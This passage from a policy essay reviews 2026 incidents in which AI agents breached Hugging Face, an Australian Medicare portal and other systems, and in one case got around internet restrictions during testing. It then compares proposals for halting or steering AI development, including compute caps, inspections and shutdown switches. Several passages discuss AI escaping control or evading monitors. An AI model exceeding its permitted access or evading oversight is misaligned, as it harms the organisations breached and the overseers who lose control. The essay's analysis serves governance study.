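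Hawley relied on the METR and Redwood assessment, which had not established when OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the assessors to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Some politicians distrusted the assessment because of limits like this. Democratic Representative Greg Casar complained that six days of supervised access for investigators OpenAI had picked was no substitute for publishing the records.

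Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) doubted that Hawley would get full answers. House members had asked for internal logs by 24 August, and OpenAI provided only some of them, a week late. The magazine saw the Senate investigation as a mild concession to growing opposition to the industry. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further. He planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

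California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance, and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. He called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), these are cases in which OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

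Two days later, Arizona's attorney general confirmed a criminal investigation of OpenAI and several other AI companies over signs that AI agents had entered banks' networks, according to Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026). She had not decided whether to bring charges, and did not name the banks or the other companies.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June, several weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. It retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

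The Australian government learned of the breach 12 weeks later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from documents released to parliament in November. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's security team reviewed past tests and had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff at the agency that runs Medicare did not see the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach might never have become known if the company had not reported it.

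Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in late September and called it "obviously unacceptable". His deputy, Richard Marles, stressed that its impact was "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Much of the anger was about OpenAI's silence. Marles had met Altman earlier in September, a week before OpenAI reported the breach, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team knew about the breach at the time of the meeting, although Altman may not have.

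Kwon flew to Sydney and apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, after Altman had declined to appear. The chair, Jo Briskey, called the breach "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said OpenAI had waited to understand the facts first, and had learned that it is better to tell people early, even with partial information (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). OpenAI was already disclosing breaches faster by then. When an agent entered a New South Wales government system shortly before the hearing, the company told the state within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

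Kwon's explanation gives governments another reason to doubt a company that claimed its tool had hit only AI chips. OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover that its agent had been in the Medicare portal, and another four to tell the portal's owner. A company whose AI system had just acted in every country at once might not know what the system had done.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans to make AI developers manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models and disclose incidents quickly. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that a new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties, and that government departments must check their systems for weaknesses by March 2027. Ministers are also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI system from breaking the law. Companies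 that report incidents promptly can expect some protection from penalties.

OpenAI will probably escape punishment. Australia's federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government also still wants to work with AI companies. Marles argued that Australia could not avoid the technology and had to engage with the companies to shape it.

### Further disclosures and pauses in training

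OpenAI kept finding more incidents. In late September it disclosed that its agents had interacted with several American government websites in unexpected ways, and CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) reports that the agents had obtained some data. By the Sydney hearing, the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day searching for incidents in tests dating back to November 2025.

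Anthropic disclosed similar problems on 30 July. Its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public learned of the earliest test at least three months after it took place. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had since reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government websites.

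Both companies then slowed some of their work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

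These pauses are some evidence that a frightening event can make developers more careful, even in a competitive industry. But the companies were responding to failures of their own systems, with regulators and customers watching. Critch's prediction is about developers who fear a rival's attack, and they might think pausing was too dangerous. The companies were also still competing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

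Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI will also give Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will look for signs that models are sabotaging work or hiding bad behaviour. It can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

The Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. According to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, so it was not a reaction to that disclosure.

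### Suspicion without retaliation

mesaoptimizer predicted that a surprise act would destroy trust and increase conflict. The intrusions of 2026 certainly damaged trust. A few hundred agents looking for test answers and statistics were enough to bring subpoenas, lawsuits and plans for new criminal laws. The suspicion grew as more incidents came to light, and spread to companies that had not caused them. Australia's planned rules would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate there. After a deliberate attack on the world's chips, governments might likewise distrust every AI developer, including any that had opposed the attack.

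The fall in public trust is harder to measure. A survey in August found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)). But the survey was done before Australians heard about the Medicare breach, so it cannot show the breach's effect.

No victim is known to have retaliated, and some got better information from the intruder afterwards than they had before. Attacks on Iran's nuclear sites led to fewer inspections, whereas the intrusions by OpenAI's agents led to faster reporting and more outside access. The most likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI did not intend to harm anyone, did little lasting damage, admitted responsibility and apologised. These conditions would not all hold for a company that destroyed other countries' chips on purpose.

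The victims also had peaceful ways to respond. California can sue a company based in the state, and Australia can set conditions for companies that want to do business there. Australia is also an American ally, and might have reacted very differently if the agent had belonged to a Chinese company. None of these cases involved two hostile nuclear powers, the situation in which a pivotal act would be most likely to start a war. A government that had lost its data centres to a foreign company might not expect a lawsuit to recover them or prevent another attack.

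## A negotiated halt with verification

A negotiated halt would have the same aim as a pivotal act, but governments would agree on the rules first and then check that others were keeping them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft that borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), all four of them researchers at MIRI, set out fifteen articles with a commentary. They admit that governments do not yet want such an agreement, and offer theirs as something for negotiators to work towards.

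### What the agreement would ban

States that joined would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much further progress would produce it, so these states would also promise to stay well short of it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but developers cannot reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. The draft instead limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which is easier to measure.

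Nobody could train a new system with more than 10²⁴ operations. This limit is deliberately low: DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the leading edge in 2025, took about three times that many operations to train, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models were over the limit. Owners could keep running these models, including existing chatbots, but could add no more than 10²³ operations of further training.

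Developers using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to hand over their code and give officials supervised access to their data. They could use only techniques on an approved list, and would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, either of whom could refuse. Developers using fewer than 10²² operations would face no restrictions. Officials could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

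Anyone who exceeded the training limits without permission would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent. This is useful when a developer may not know what its system will do.

### Finding and watching the chips

Limits on training are enforceable only if inspectors know where the chips are. The draft measures computing power in units of Nvidia's H100 chip. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building open to inspection. The table shows how quickly groups of different sizes could reach the training limits, and when Scher and colleagues expect governments to have registered them.

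| Number of H100s | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The largest sites are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. Satellites can detect their power lines and the heat they give off. Aluminium smelters use a similar amount of electricity, so inspectors might visit every one to make sure nobody has secretly turned it into a data centre. For smaller sites, governments would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, informers and undercover operations against smugglers. The draft treaty gives states 120 days to find and declare every group above the limit, but the researchers' timetable allows two years for the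 smallest.

Smuggled chips are harder to account for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A hidden site with 10,000 of them could exceed the limit in little more than a day.

New chips should be easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print them. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. But China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

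Inspectors would also have to check what the chips were doing. Training a model requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished one does, so connecting them with slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors could also measure power use and rerun some of the work that an owner had declared. If they still could not tell what the chips were being used for, the owner would have to switch them off. Chips that can be reliably monitored from a distance might take two to five years to develop, so at first inspectors would have to visit in person.

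A state that suspected a secret site could ask for a surprise inspection, and the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But the agreement's Executive Council would have to approve the inspection unanimously, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the information the agreement's staff collect and letting each continue to spy on the other. In practice, both countries would rely heavily on their intelligence agencies, and a refusal to allow an inspection would itself be a warning.

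### Limits on research

Counting chips would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to do more with fewer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² a little over four years from now. A developer could then train it on 16 H100 chips in a week without telling anyone. The transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, seems to have produced roughly two years of such progress at once.

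The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. It also restricts research into better AI chips and into ways of training one system across many small sites. Researchers could still work on applications such as drug discovery, and the draft allows exceptions for testing the safety of AI systems. Unlike burning all GPUs, the ban would leave alignment researchers with chips and existing models.

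Even a partly successful ban on AI research could gain a lot of time. If the ban slowed progress so that the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of only 1.3 a year, a reduction that would otherwise take four years would take more than seventeen. But a ban on research is much harder to check than a ban on large data centres. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are essential. Under their proposal, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Informers could get asylum. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers could still work on an entirely different approach to AI without attracting attention.

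### Who joins first

The United States and China would have to join an agreement first because neither gains much time by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. The researchers believe the two countries could together persuade nearly every other state to join, partly by offering security and supervised access to AI chips. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

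Governments that do not want a halt now could still prepare for one. Barnett and Scher use the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping AI development on demand. They argue that even people who disagree about the danger should want humanity to be able to stop if it decides to, and that the monitoring involved would also help against terrorism. A halt could follow later and might last for decades. One drawback they list is that it is "not a complete strategy", since someone still has to use the time to make AI safe.

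Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could begin preparing by promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. The two countries could then set up secure lines between officials, confidentially report their most consequential AI systems to each other every year, and give notice of large training runs. After that, they could test inspection methods while negotiating the limits. Several of these steps would help even if no halt followed, including the secure lines, which the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had wanted.

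But an Off Switch would also make a pivotal act easier. An attacker could use a register of the world's AI chips as a list of targets, and could stop a data centre with the remote controls meant for inspectors. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that chips gathered in known places are easier to disable. A government that secretly gained sole control of such a system could shut down its rivals' AI without inventing superhuman tools.

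### From sanctions to air strikes

A state that refused to join would first lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. It might still be able to rent monitored chips in member countries. If it appeared to be building dangerous AI, members could impose sanctions, freeze its assets, deny its citizens visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. Beyond that, a member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging AI projects through cyberattacks, seizing chips and using military force to destroy them.

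A state leaving the agreement would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its chip-making equipment. It could still face attack afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence.

In a 2023 article in *Time*, Yudkowsky called for all large GPU clusters to shut down, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and for a limit on computing that would fall as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement broke the moratorium, he wanted member countries to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) recounts. Some readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes. He replied that he was not, but that members should be willing to destroy the data centre even if its owner had nuclear weapons.

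Scher and colleagues keep the air strikes but add conditions. The attacking state must have credible evidence, and the attack must be necessary, proportionate and, except in an emergency, a last resort. The attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards. Similar treaties leave this unsaid, but the researchers spell it out because they think the threat is essential to the agreement and want to make it harder to abuse.

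The draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits is trying to build superintelligence, so even under these conditions, a country that had never joined could be attacked for training a model no larger than some that people could already download in 2025. The attack would have to be proportionate, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether it was.

The draft justifies such attacks as self-defence under the UN Charter. A critic of Yudkowsky's article had objected that no treaty he knew of allowed members to use force against an outsider that had not attacked one of them first. The draft calls the attacks "pre-emptive", but many would be preventive, since the target might be years from superintelligence. The attacks would also achieve little if dangerous development were hard to detect or could quickly resume. According to MIRI, the underlying assumption is that others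 can detect dangerous progress and interrupt it before anyone builds AI smarter than people.

### What would still separate a halt from a pivotal act

Suppose a country outside the agreement builds a large data centre to train a forbidden system, and a member destroys it. Unlike the company's rivals in the chip example, the country's leaders would have known the rule and the penalty for years, and could have stopped work or let inspectors in. The warning would also make the attack easier for them to understand, and give them less reason to think their missiles would be attacked next.

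Even if the target knows the rule, a strike could come as a complete surprise, because the attacker can delay its public statement until "security permits" and can skip the sanctions in an emergency. If the target had nuclear weapons, the danger of war might be almost as great as after a pivotal act, because a country outside the agreement would not have promised to refrain from retaliating.

Countries outside the agreement would not have consented to its rules, and small members would have consented to rules that others could change. The United States and China could amend the agreement without a vote of the other members, and a country that disliked the new limits could leave only by giving up its large data centres. The draft would also let either of these two founders block council rulings against itself, so the two states most able to break the rules would be hard to punish. Baruch wanted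 no veto on penalties.

Countries outside the agreement might therefore see it as two great powers dividing the world's AI between them. Scher and colleagues point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members even though it treats nuclear and non-nuclear states differently. A better answer is that the founders would be under the same limits as everyone else. Whoever carries out a pivotal act keeps the powerful AI it denies to others, whereas under the agreement the United States would give up its lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also a warning, because India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons outside it, and Scher and colleagues think even one superintelligence would be too many.

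In the earlier model, the halt mainly lowers *m*, the danger from the enforcing AI, because inspectors, customs officers and aircraft can operate without a superhuman system. It also lowers *c*, the danger of an existential conflict, if most states join and the rest are weak, but that advantage could disappear if a major nuclear power refused. Public support for a halt would not settle whether governments could use force in that case.

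### Guarding against the enforcer

The people running the halt could also abuse it. They would control where AI chips are allowed, watch how developers used them and track researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could misuse these powers, but argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, between one and ten people might end up with more power than any government has had. Narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries would reduce the danger of abuse, but their draft leaves the main decisions to two governments.

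A more recent proposal, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, would spread control much more widely. It builds on Hendrycks and colleagues' regime of deterrence by sabotage, but adds an international organisation that would put most of the world's advanced AI chips into a few monitored facilities. The organisation would develop AI there cautiously and could pause the work, so this is not a permanent halt. States would use the resulting systems for approved purposes, and the strategy would forbid development outside the facilities above a certain amount of computing.

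Enforcement would have two layers, so that neither the organisation nor any single state could control everything. The organisation could punish a state by cutting off its access to the best AI models and, for serious offences, to computing power. Member states would hold remote off switches for the chips. A large minority of states, perhaps 30%, could use them to shut down a dangerous project even if the organisation or a majority wanted it to continue. If the organisation tried to seize power, states with suitable weapons could bomb its facilities, which would be in remote places for that reason.

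The organisation would also face political checks. It would begin with a strong executive, modelled on the body that ran the European Coal and Steel Community after the Second World War. Member states would appoint its leaders for fixed terms, and a parliament could dismiss them. The organisation could use its most advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making later systems safe and building defences.

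The MIRI draft and this strategy would tend to fail in opposite ways. Under the MIRI draft, either of two governments can stop the council from acting. Under the strategy, a minority can start a shutdown, so if there were 40 members, 12 could switch off a project that the other 28 considered safe. They might do so because of a false alarm, or to extract concessions on something else. The low threshold makes it hard for a dictator to take over the organisation, but it also makes the organisation's AI less dependable for the countries that rely on it. If the organisation lost control of an AI system, the switches would help only if somebody noticed in time and the system had not found a way around them.

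The route to this shared control could also be dangerous. The strategy's author suggests that France, Britain and other European countries could press the leading AI powers to join by warning that they would escalate if others developed AI past certain points without cooperating. The pressure would begin with measures such as market restrictions and could end with missile strikes on data centres. The author expects the warnings to persuade other governments that cooperation is in their interest, but is not certain the approach would do more good than harm. A government that received such a warning might instead protect its data centres and speed up its AI development.

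### Whether a halt could come in time and last

A halt might come too late for limits on training to be enough. Once a dangerous system exists, inspectors have to control how people run it as well as whether they train another. Controlling use is much harder, because inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden AI research from ordinary use. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing systems could speed up AI research enough for this to matter. Developers have since built far more capable systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had already been trained, so a limit on new training would not have stopped them.

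Scher and colleagues respond that this is a reason to set low limits soon, before more chips spread and governments build secret data centres. But the systems most likely to frighten governments into agreeing may be ones that already exist. Preparing inspections in advance would let a halt begin sooner after governments became alarmed, although it could not remove a model that somebody had already copied.

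A determined state might also cheat. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons while running a secret programme that employed about 40,000 people, and Western intelligence agencies did not learn its true size until scientists defected. A large AI project would be easier to detect because it needs so much electricity, but it would also need fewer people, so fewer could defect. The MIRI draft promises asylum to informers, which addresses the right problem, but the Soviet case suggests that a state could cheat for years before one came forward.

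Keeping existing chips also makes open cheating easier. A member that announced it was leaving and refused to give up its data centres could start training at once, and the others might have little time to stop it. Destroying all the chips and the factories that make them could give them a decade or more, according to Scher and colleagues, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI. The United States and China could instead install switches that let each shut down the other's chips, or design new chips to stop working unless several countries regularly renew permission. These controls would be much stronger than today's but far weaker than tools for tracking down every chip in the world.

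How long the agreement has to hold depends on how hard alignment is. Some AI companies hope AI systems can do much of the alignment research, and if they can, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because the early systems might not be capable or trustworthy enough to do the work. They think a five-year pause could greatly reduce the risk but might still be too short. They would want years of success in alignment research, and better protection against misuse and the concentration of power, before the limits are lifted.

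Over decades, better algorithms could make the agreement's tools inadequate. If researchers found a way to train dangerous AI on home computers, inspectors would have to watch homes as well as data centres. Scher and colleagues think this might be impossible and would certainly be wrong. They also admit that world leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project was close to success against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

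## Step-by-step routes without a global halt

Some people look for ways to reduce the danger while development continues, rather than seeking a negotiated halt. They include AI researchers who reject pivotal acts and policy analysts who worry mainly about war between the United States and China. Both groups would rely on many separate measures, most of them public, taken by companies and governments that already have the authority to act.

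### Critch's pivotal process

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, posted in June 2022, Critch agrees that humanity has to change course substantially, but he objects to having one person, institution or AI system make the whole change. In a pivotal process, several states and companies would each make part of it.

Critch's example is the "AI immune system" mentioned earlier, with its secure internet and its pulse devices for shutting down rogue AI. Some institutions might design and build the devices, and others might install them in their own countries. He wants to discuss how a large change comes about, so he asks readers to assume that this would make the world safe, but he does not claim that it would.

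He claims that the process would be safer than a pivotal act because institutions could build the system in pieces, without changing the whole world at once. He also claims it would be easier, because nobody would alarm others by preparing to transform the world alone, and no laboratory would have to recruit people willing to attack their neighbours.

The claim about safety is more convincing. If one country's pulse devices went off by mistake, others could learn from the accident before installing their own. The process is easier only in that it would provoke less resistance, and it needs many more institutions to cooperate. If twenty governments each had an independent 90% chance of installing their part, the chance that all twenty would do so is only about 12%. Critch admits that the coordination problems are very hard and does not predict that humanity will solve them.

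### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered in the comments with a list of hostile questions. He asked whether making the internet "way more secure" meant having superhuman AI systems rewrite its software. He asked Critch to describe the "world global dictatorship" that would run the pulse devices, including how it would monitor every computer and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He also asked whether drones would kill political leaders who stood in the way, and who would control the drones. He argued that until Critch was more specific, nobody could tell whether his proposal was less frightening than burning all GPUs.

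Another reader, who knew a good deal about hardware security, argued that making computers safe from hackers doesn't require superhuman AI. Engineers can already build equipment that is nearly impossible to hack, such as the computers in some satellites. This equipment uses specialised chips, runs code that nobody can alter, has few connections to the outside, and may include several computers that check each other's results.

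A second reader replied that a system for detecting rogue AI could not be that simple. It would have to analyse data from a vast number of untrusted machines, and its owners would keep updating it, so a clever attacker would have many ways to compromise it. A hostile AI system might suppress the alarm long enough to disable some of the pulse devices or move to shielded computers.

The first reader thought that even non-nuclear pulse devices rely on explosives, so acting on a false alarm could amount to launching a missile. If the network were American and the suspect computers were in China or Russia, the United States would be firing at a nuclear power.

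Yudkowsky is right that the example involves a good deal of unstated coercion. If one unsafe project is enough for a catastrophe, and an immune system covers 90% of the world's computers, a reckless developer could move to the other 10%. Somebody would have to pressure the countries that refused, and Critch does not say who. The monitoring would be intrusive even in countries that agreed to it.

But this need not lead to a world dictatorship, because each government could control the devices on its own territory. China, for example, would decide whether to fire one in Shanghai. Governments already divide the policing of nuclear material in roughly this way, with national authorities guarding it and international inspectors checking their accounts. Dividing control would still leave coercion in place, but it would make the system harder for one actor to seize.

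Yudkowsky's reply also does not address Critch's main claim that rival laboratories and armies would react less dangerously to a public programme run by many states than to one laboratory's plan. His demand for detail applies to his own position too, since he told Ngo he had an easier pivotal act in mind but did not name it.

### Christiano's account of many contributions

The immune system needs nearly complete coverage to work, however many institutions build it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a route in which no single measure has to succeed. He accepts much of Yudkowsky's case. He thinks AI systems may well take control from humanity permanently, and that people may never broadly agree about the danger beforehand. In 2019 he gave humanity an even chance of rising to such a challenge, and the response to COVID-19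 made him more pessimistic. Even so, he calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided.

Christiano describes three ways aligned AI systems could shorten the period of danger. They could speed up alignment research, which would give other developers better methods to copy. They could demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is. And they could use up the "free energy" that an unaligned system might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. He does not say what this energy is, but unfixed security flaws and profitable work that no AI system yet does would be natural examples. If aligned systems had already fixed the flaws and taken the work, an unaligned system would find it harder to acquire money and computers.

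Several small measures can together reduce AI risk substantially. Five independent measures that each removed 10% of the remaining risk would together remove about 41%, lowering it from 50% to about 30%. These numbers are hypothetical, and the calculation holds only if each measure reduces the danger from every developer. Yudkowsky's careless developer might ignore the research and dismiss the demonstrations. Using up free energy could still help against such a developer, unless its AI system was already far stronger than everyone else's.

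Christiano considers such a sudden lead unlikely. He expects that before any system can overpower humanity with molecular machines, slightly weaker ones will have transformed research or killed people in more ordinary ways. A system that hid its abilities would do badly in training, because developers train for impressive results. He also thinks AI systems will be useful for alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous, since checking an idea is usually much easier than coming up with it. Yudkowsky expects larger jumps and doubts that people could check the ideas that matter.

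Christiano warns that he mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them. He also concedes that AI might go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition within months, which would leave little time for any of his three methods. The intrusions of 2026 fit his view better than Yudkowsky's, because AI systems misbehaved seriously while they were still too weak to overpower anyone, and companies and governments learned from it. However, the intrusions are only weak evidence about how much warning more capable systems would give.

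Christiano also compares the act with ordinary politics, which Wentworth had complained that Critch failed to do. A laboratory powerful enough to restrict the world's computers could also impose a new world order, so existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their survival. Christiano thinks that only extreme confidence about how governments behave could justify choosing this route over conventional efforts to influence policy, and that Yudkowsky does not know enough about government to be that confident. A sufficient change in policy would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano thinks it is much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks human survival is, although he does not give a figure.

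### Restraint and resilience between rivals

Christiano says little about what rival states should do in the meantime. Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND analysts who criticised MAIM, addresses that problem in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He also expects AI to improve in many small steps. He thinks it will advance faster in some fields than in others, and that its discoveries will often take years to turn into practical power because people have to test them and build factories. If he is right, there will be no single day on which one country becomes able to dominate the rest.

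Mazarr expects a series of separate dangers instead, such as a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen or an AI system that escapes control. Bombing another great power's data centres would do nothing about most of these. He also doubts that the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

His alternative, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", has four parts:

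- **Restraint and reassurance.** The two countries would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would coordinate against shared dangers such as AI-designed biological weapons.
- **Intelligence.** The United States would learn as much as it could about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and would improve its ability to detect accidents and trace attacks.
- **Investment.** It would keep developing AI so as not to fall decisively behind.
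- **Resilience.** It would hide, disperse and fortify its AI infrastructure, strengthen its cyberdefences and prepare the country to keep functioning when important systems fail.

Mazarr considers resilience the most important part. He wants any government tempted to launch a surprise attack with advanced AI to expect retaliation, as both superpowers did in the Cold War.

He admits that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough, and that leaders who expect a sudden breakthrough may act rashly even if they are wrong to expect one. Another problem is that the parts of his plan conflict. A country that hides its data centres denies its rival the information each side needs to stay calm, and makes a later halt harder for inspectors to verify. Continued investment also keeps the race going. In terms of the earlier model, the plan would do more to reduce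 *c*, the danger of an existential conflict, than *a*, the danger from AI itself.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar approach in a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and responding afterwards. A country that can do this doesn't have to launch its missiles on a warning that may be false. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their aim is to avoid disaster however the race to AGI turns out, and to leave leaders with as many options as possible. They say the strategy is not a way to win the race or to slow it down.

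This could still weaken the motive to race. In the earlier example from Abraham and colleagues' model, a country gained 24 by accelerating alone. If better defences raise the loser's payoff from 20 to 60, that gain drops to 12. If each country puts the harm from the added danger at 20, both would have accelerated without the better defences, but with them neither would want to accelerate alone.

Resilience would also make a pivotal act harder, because chips spread across many protected sites are harder to destroy. But it would protect careless developers' chips too. If an AI system escaped control inside a fortified data centre, outsiders would find it harder to shut down.

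### Agreements prepared before a crisis

The British policy institute Chatham House wants countries to be able to use a shock to agree on international AI rules, while Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller want them to be able to survive one. In Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding international rules on advanced AI are close to impossible for now, because the United States does not want to constrain its own industry and China cannot accept outside access to its companies' models and training methods. They think a crisis could change this, as the 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on nuclear safety and the 2008 financial crash led to stricter rules for banks.

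Governments do not always respond so well. COVID-19 officially killed more than 7 million people, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 to 36.3 million. Yet the pandemic led to few lasting international arrangements for handling similar threats. Countries disputed where the disease came from, blamed each other and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization had no enforcement powers.

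Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from such cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if the problem is undeniable, the harm falls on all the major powers alike, people already trust the relevant technical experts, and suitable institutions already exist.

By these criteria, a pivotal act would be a poor way to bring governments together. Its origin might be disputed, and once it was known, the victims would have someone to blame. The act would also harm countries unequally if it spared the allies of whoever carried it out. The intrusions by OpenAI's agents also met few of the criteria, since they did limited damage and the blame fell mainly on one company. They have led to plans for new national rules in Australia, much as the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack led Britain to reform its response to cyberattacks but did little to change international rules.

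Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want officials to draft agreements in advance. Officials would settle the basic obligations, the wording and the general approach to enforcement, but governments could add or remove parts to suit the emergency. Existing bodies would do as much of the enforcement as possible. For example, an amendment phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, was fully drafted years before governments agreed on it in 2016. Having the draft ready sped up the final negotiations.

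The drafts would include "red lines", risks that states have agreed in advance not to accept. Crossing one would trigger a prepared response, such as compulsory reports about AI-assisted work on biological weapons. Some of this would not need a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to market failures caused by AI.

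Governments would also prepare emergency powers at home. Public AI safety institutes, which now mostly study and advise, would receive formal duties in a crisis and the money to carry them out. Laws would define in advance what triggers the emergency powers, and elected bodies would hold officials to account for using them. Engineers would need tools to shut down a dangerous model or quickly repair vulnerable systems, and companies would have to share more about their models' failures.

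These powers resemble the emergency shutdown devices that Critch favours, but a public authority would hold them and a published law would limit their use. A government could still abuse them by calling a political problem an AI emergency, or by keeping them after the danger had passed. Shutting down a model that hospitals or banks depended on could also do more harm than the original fault.

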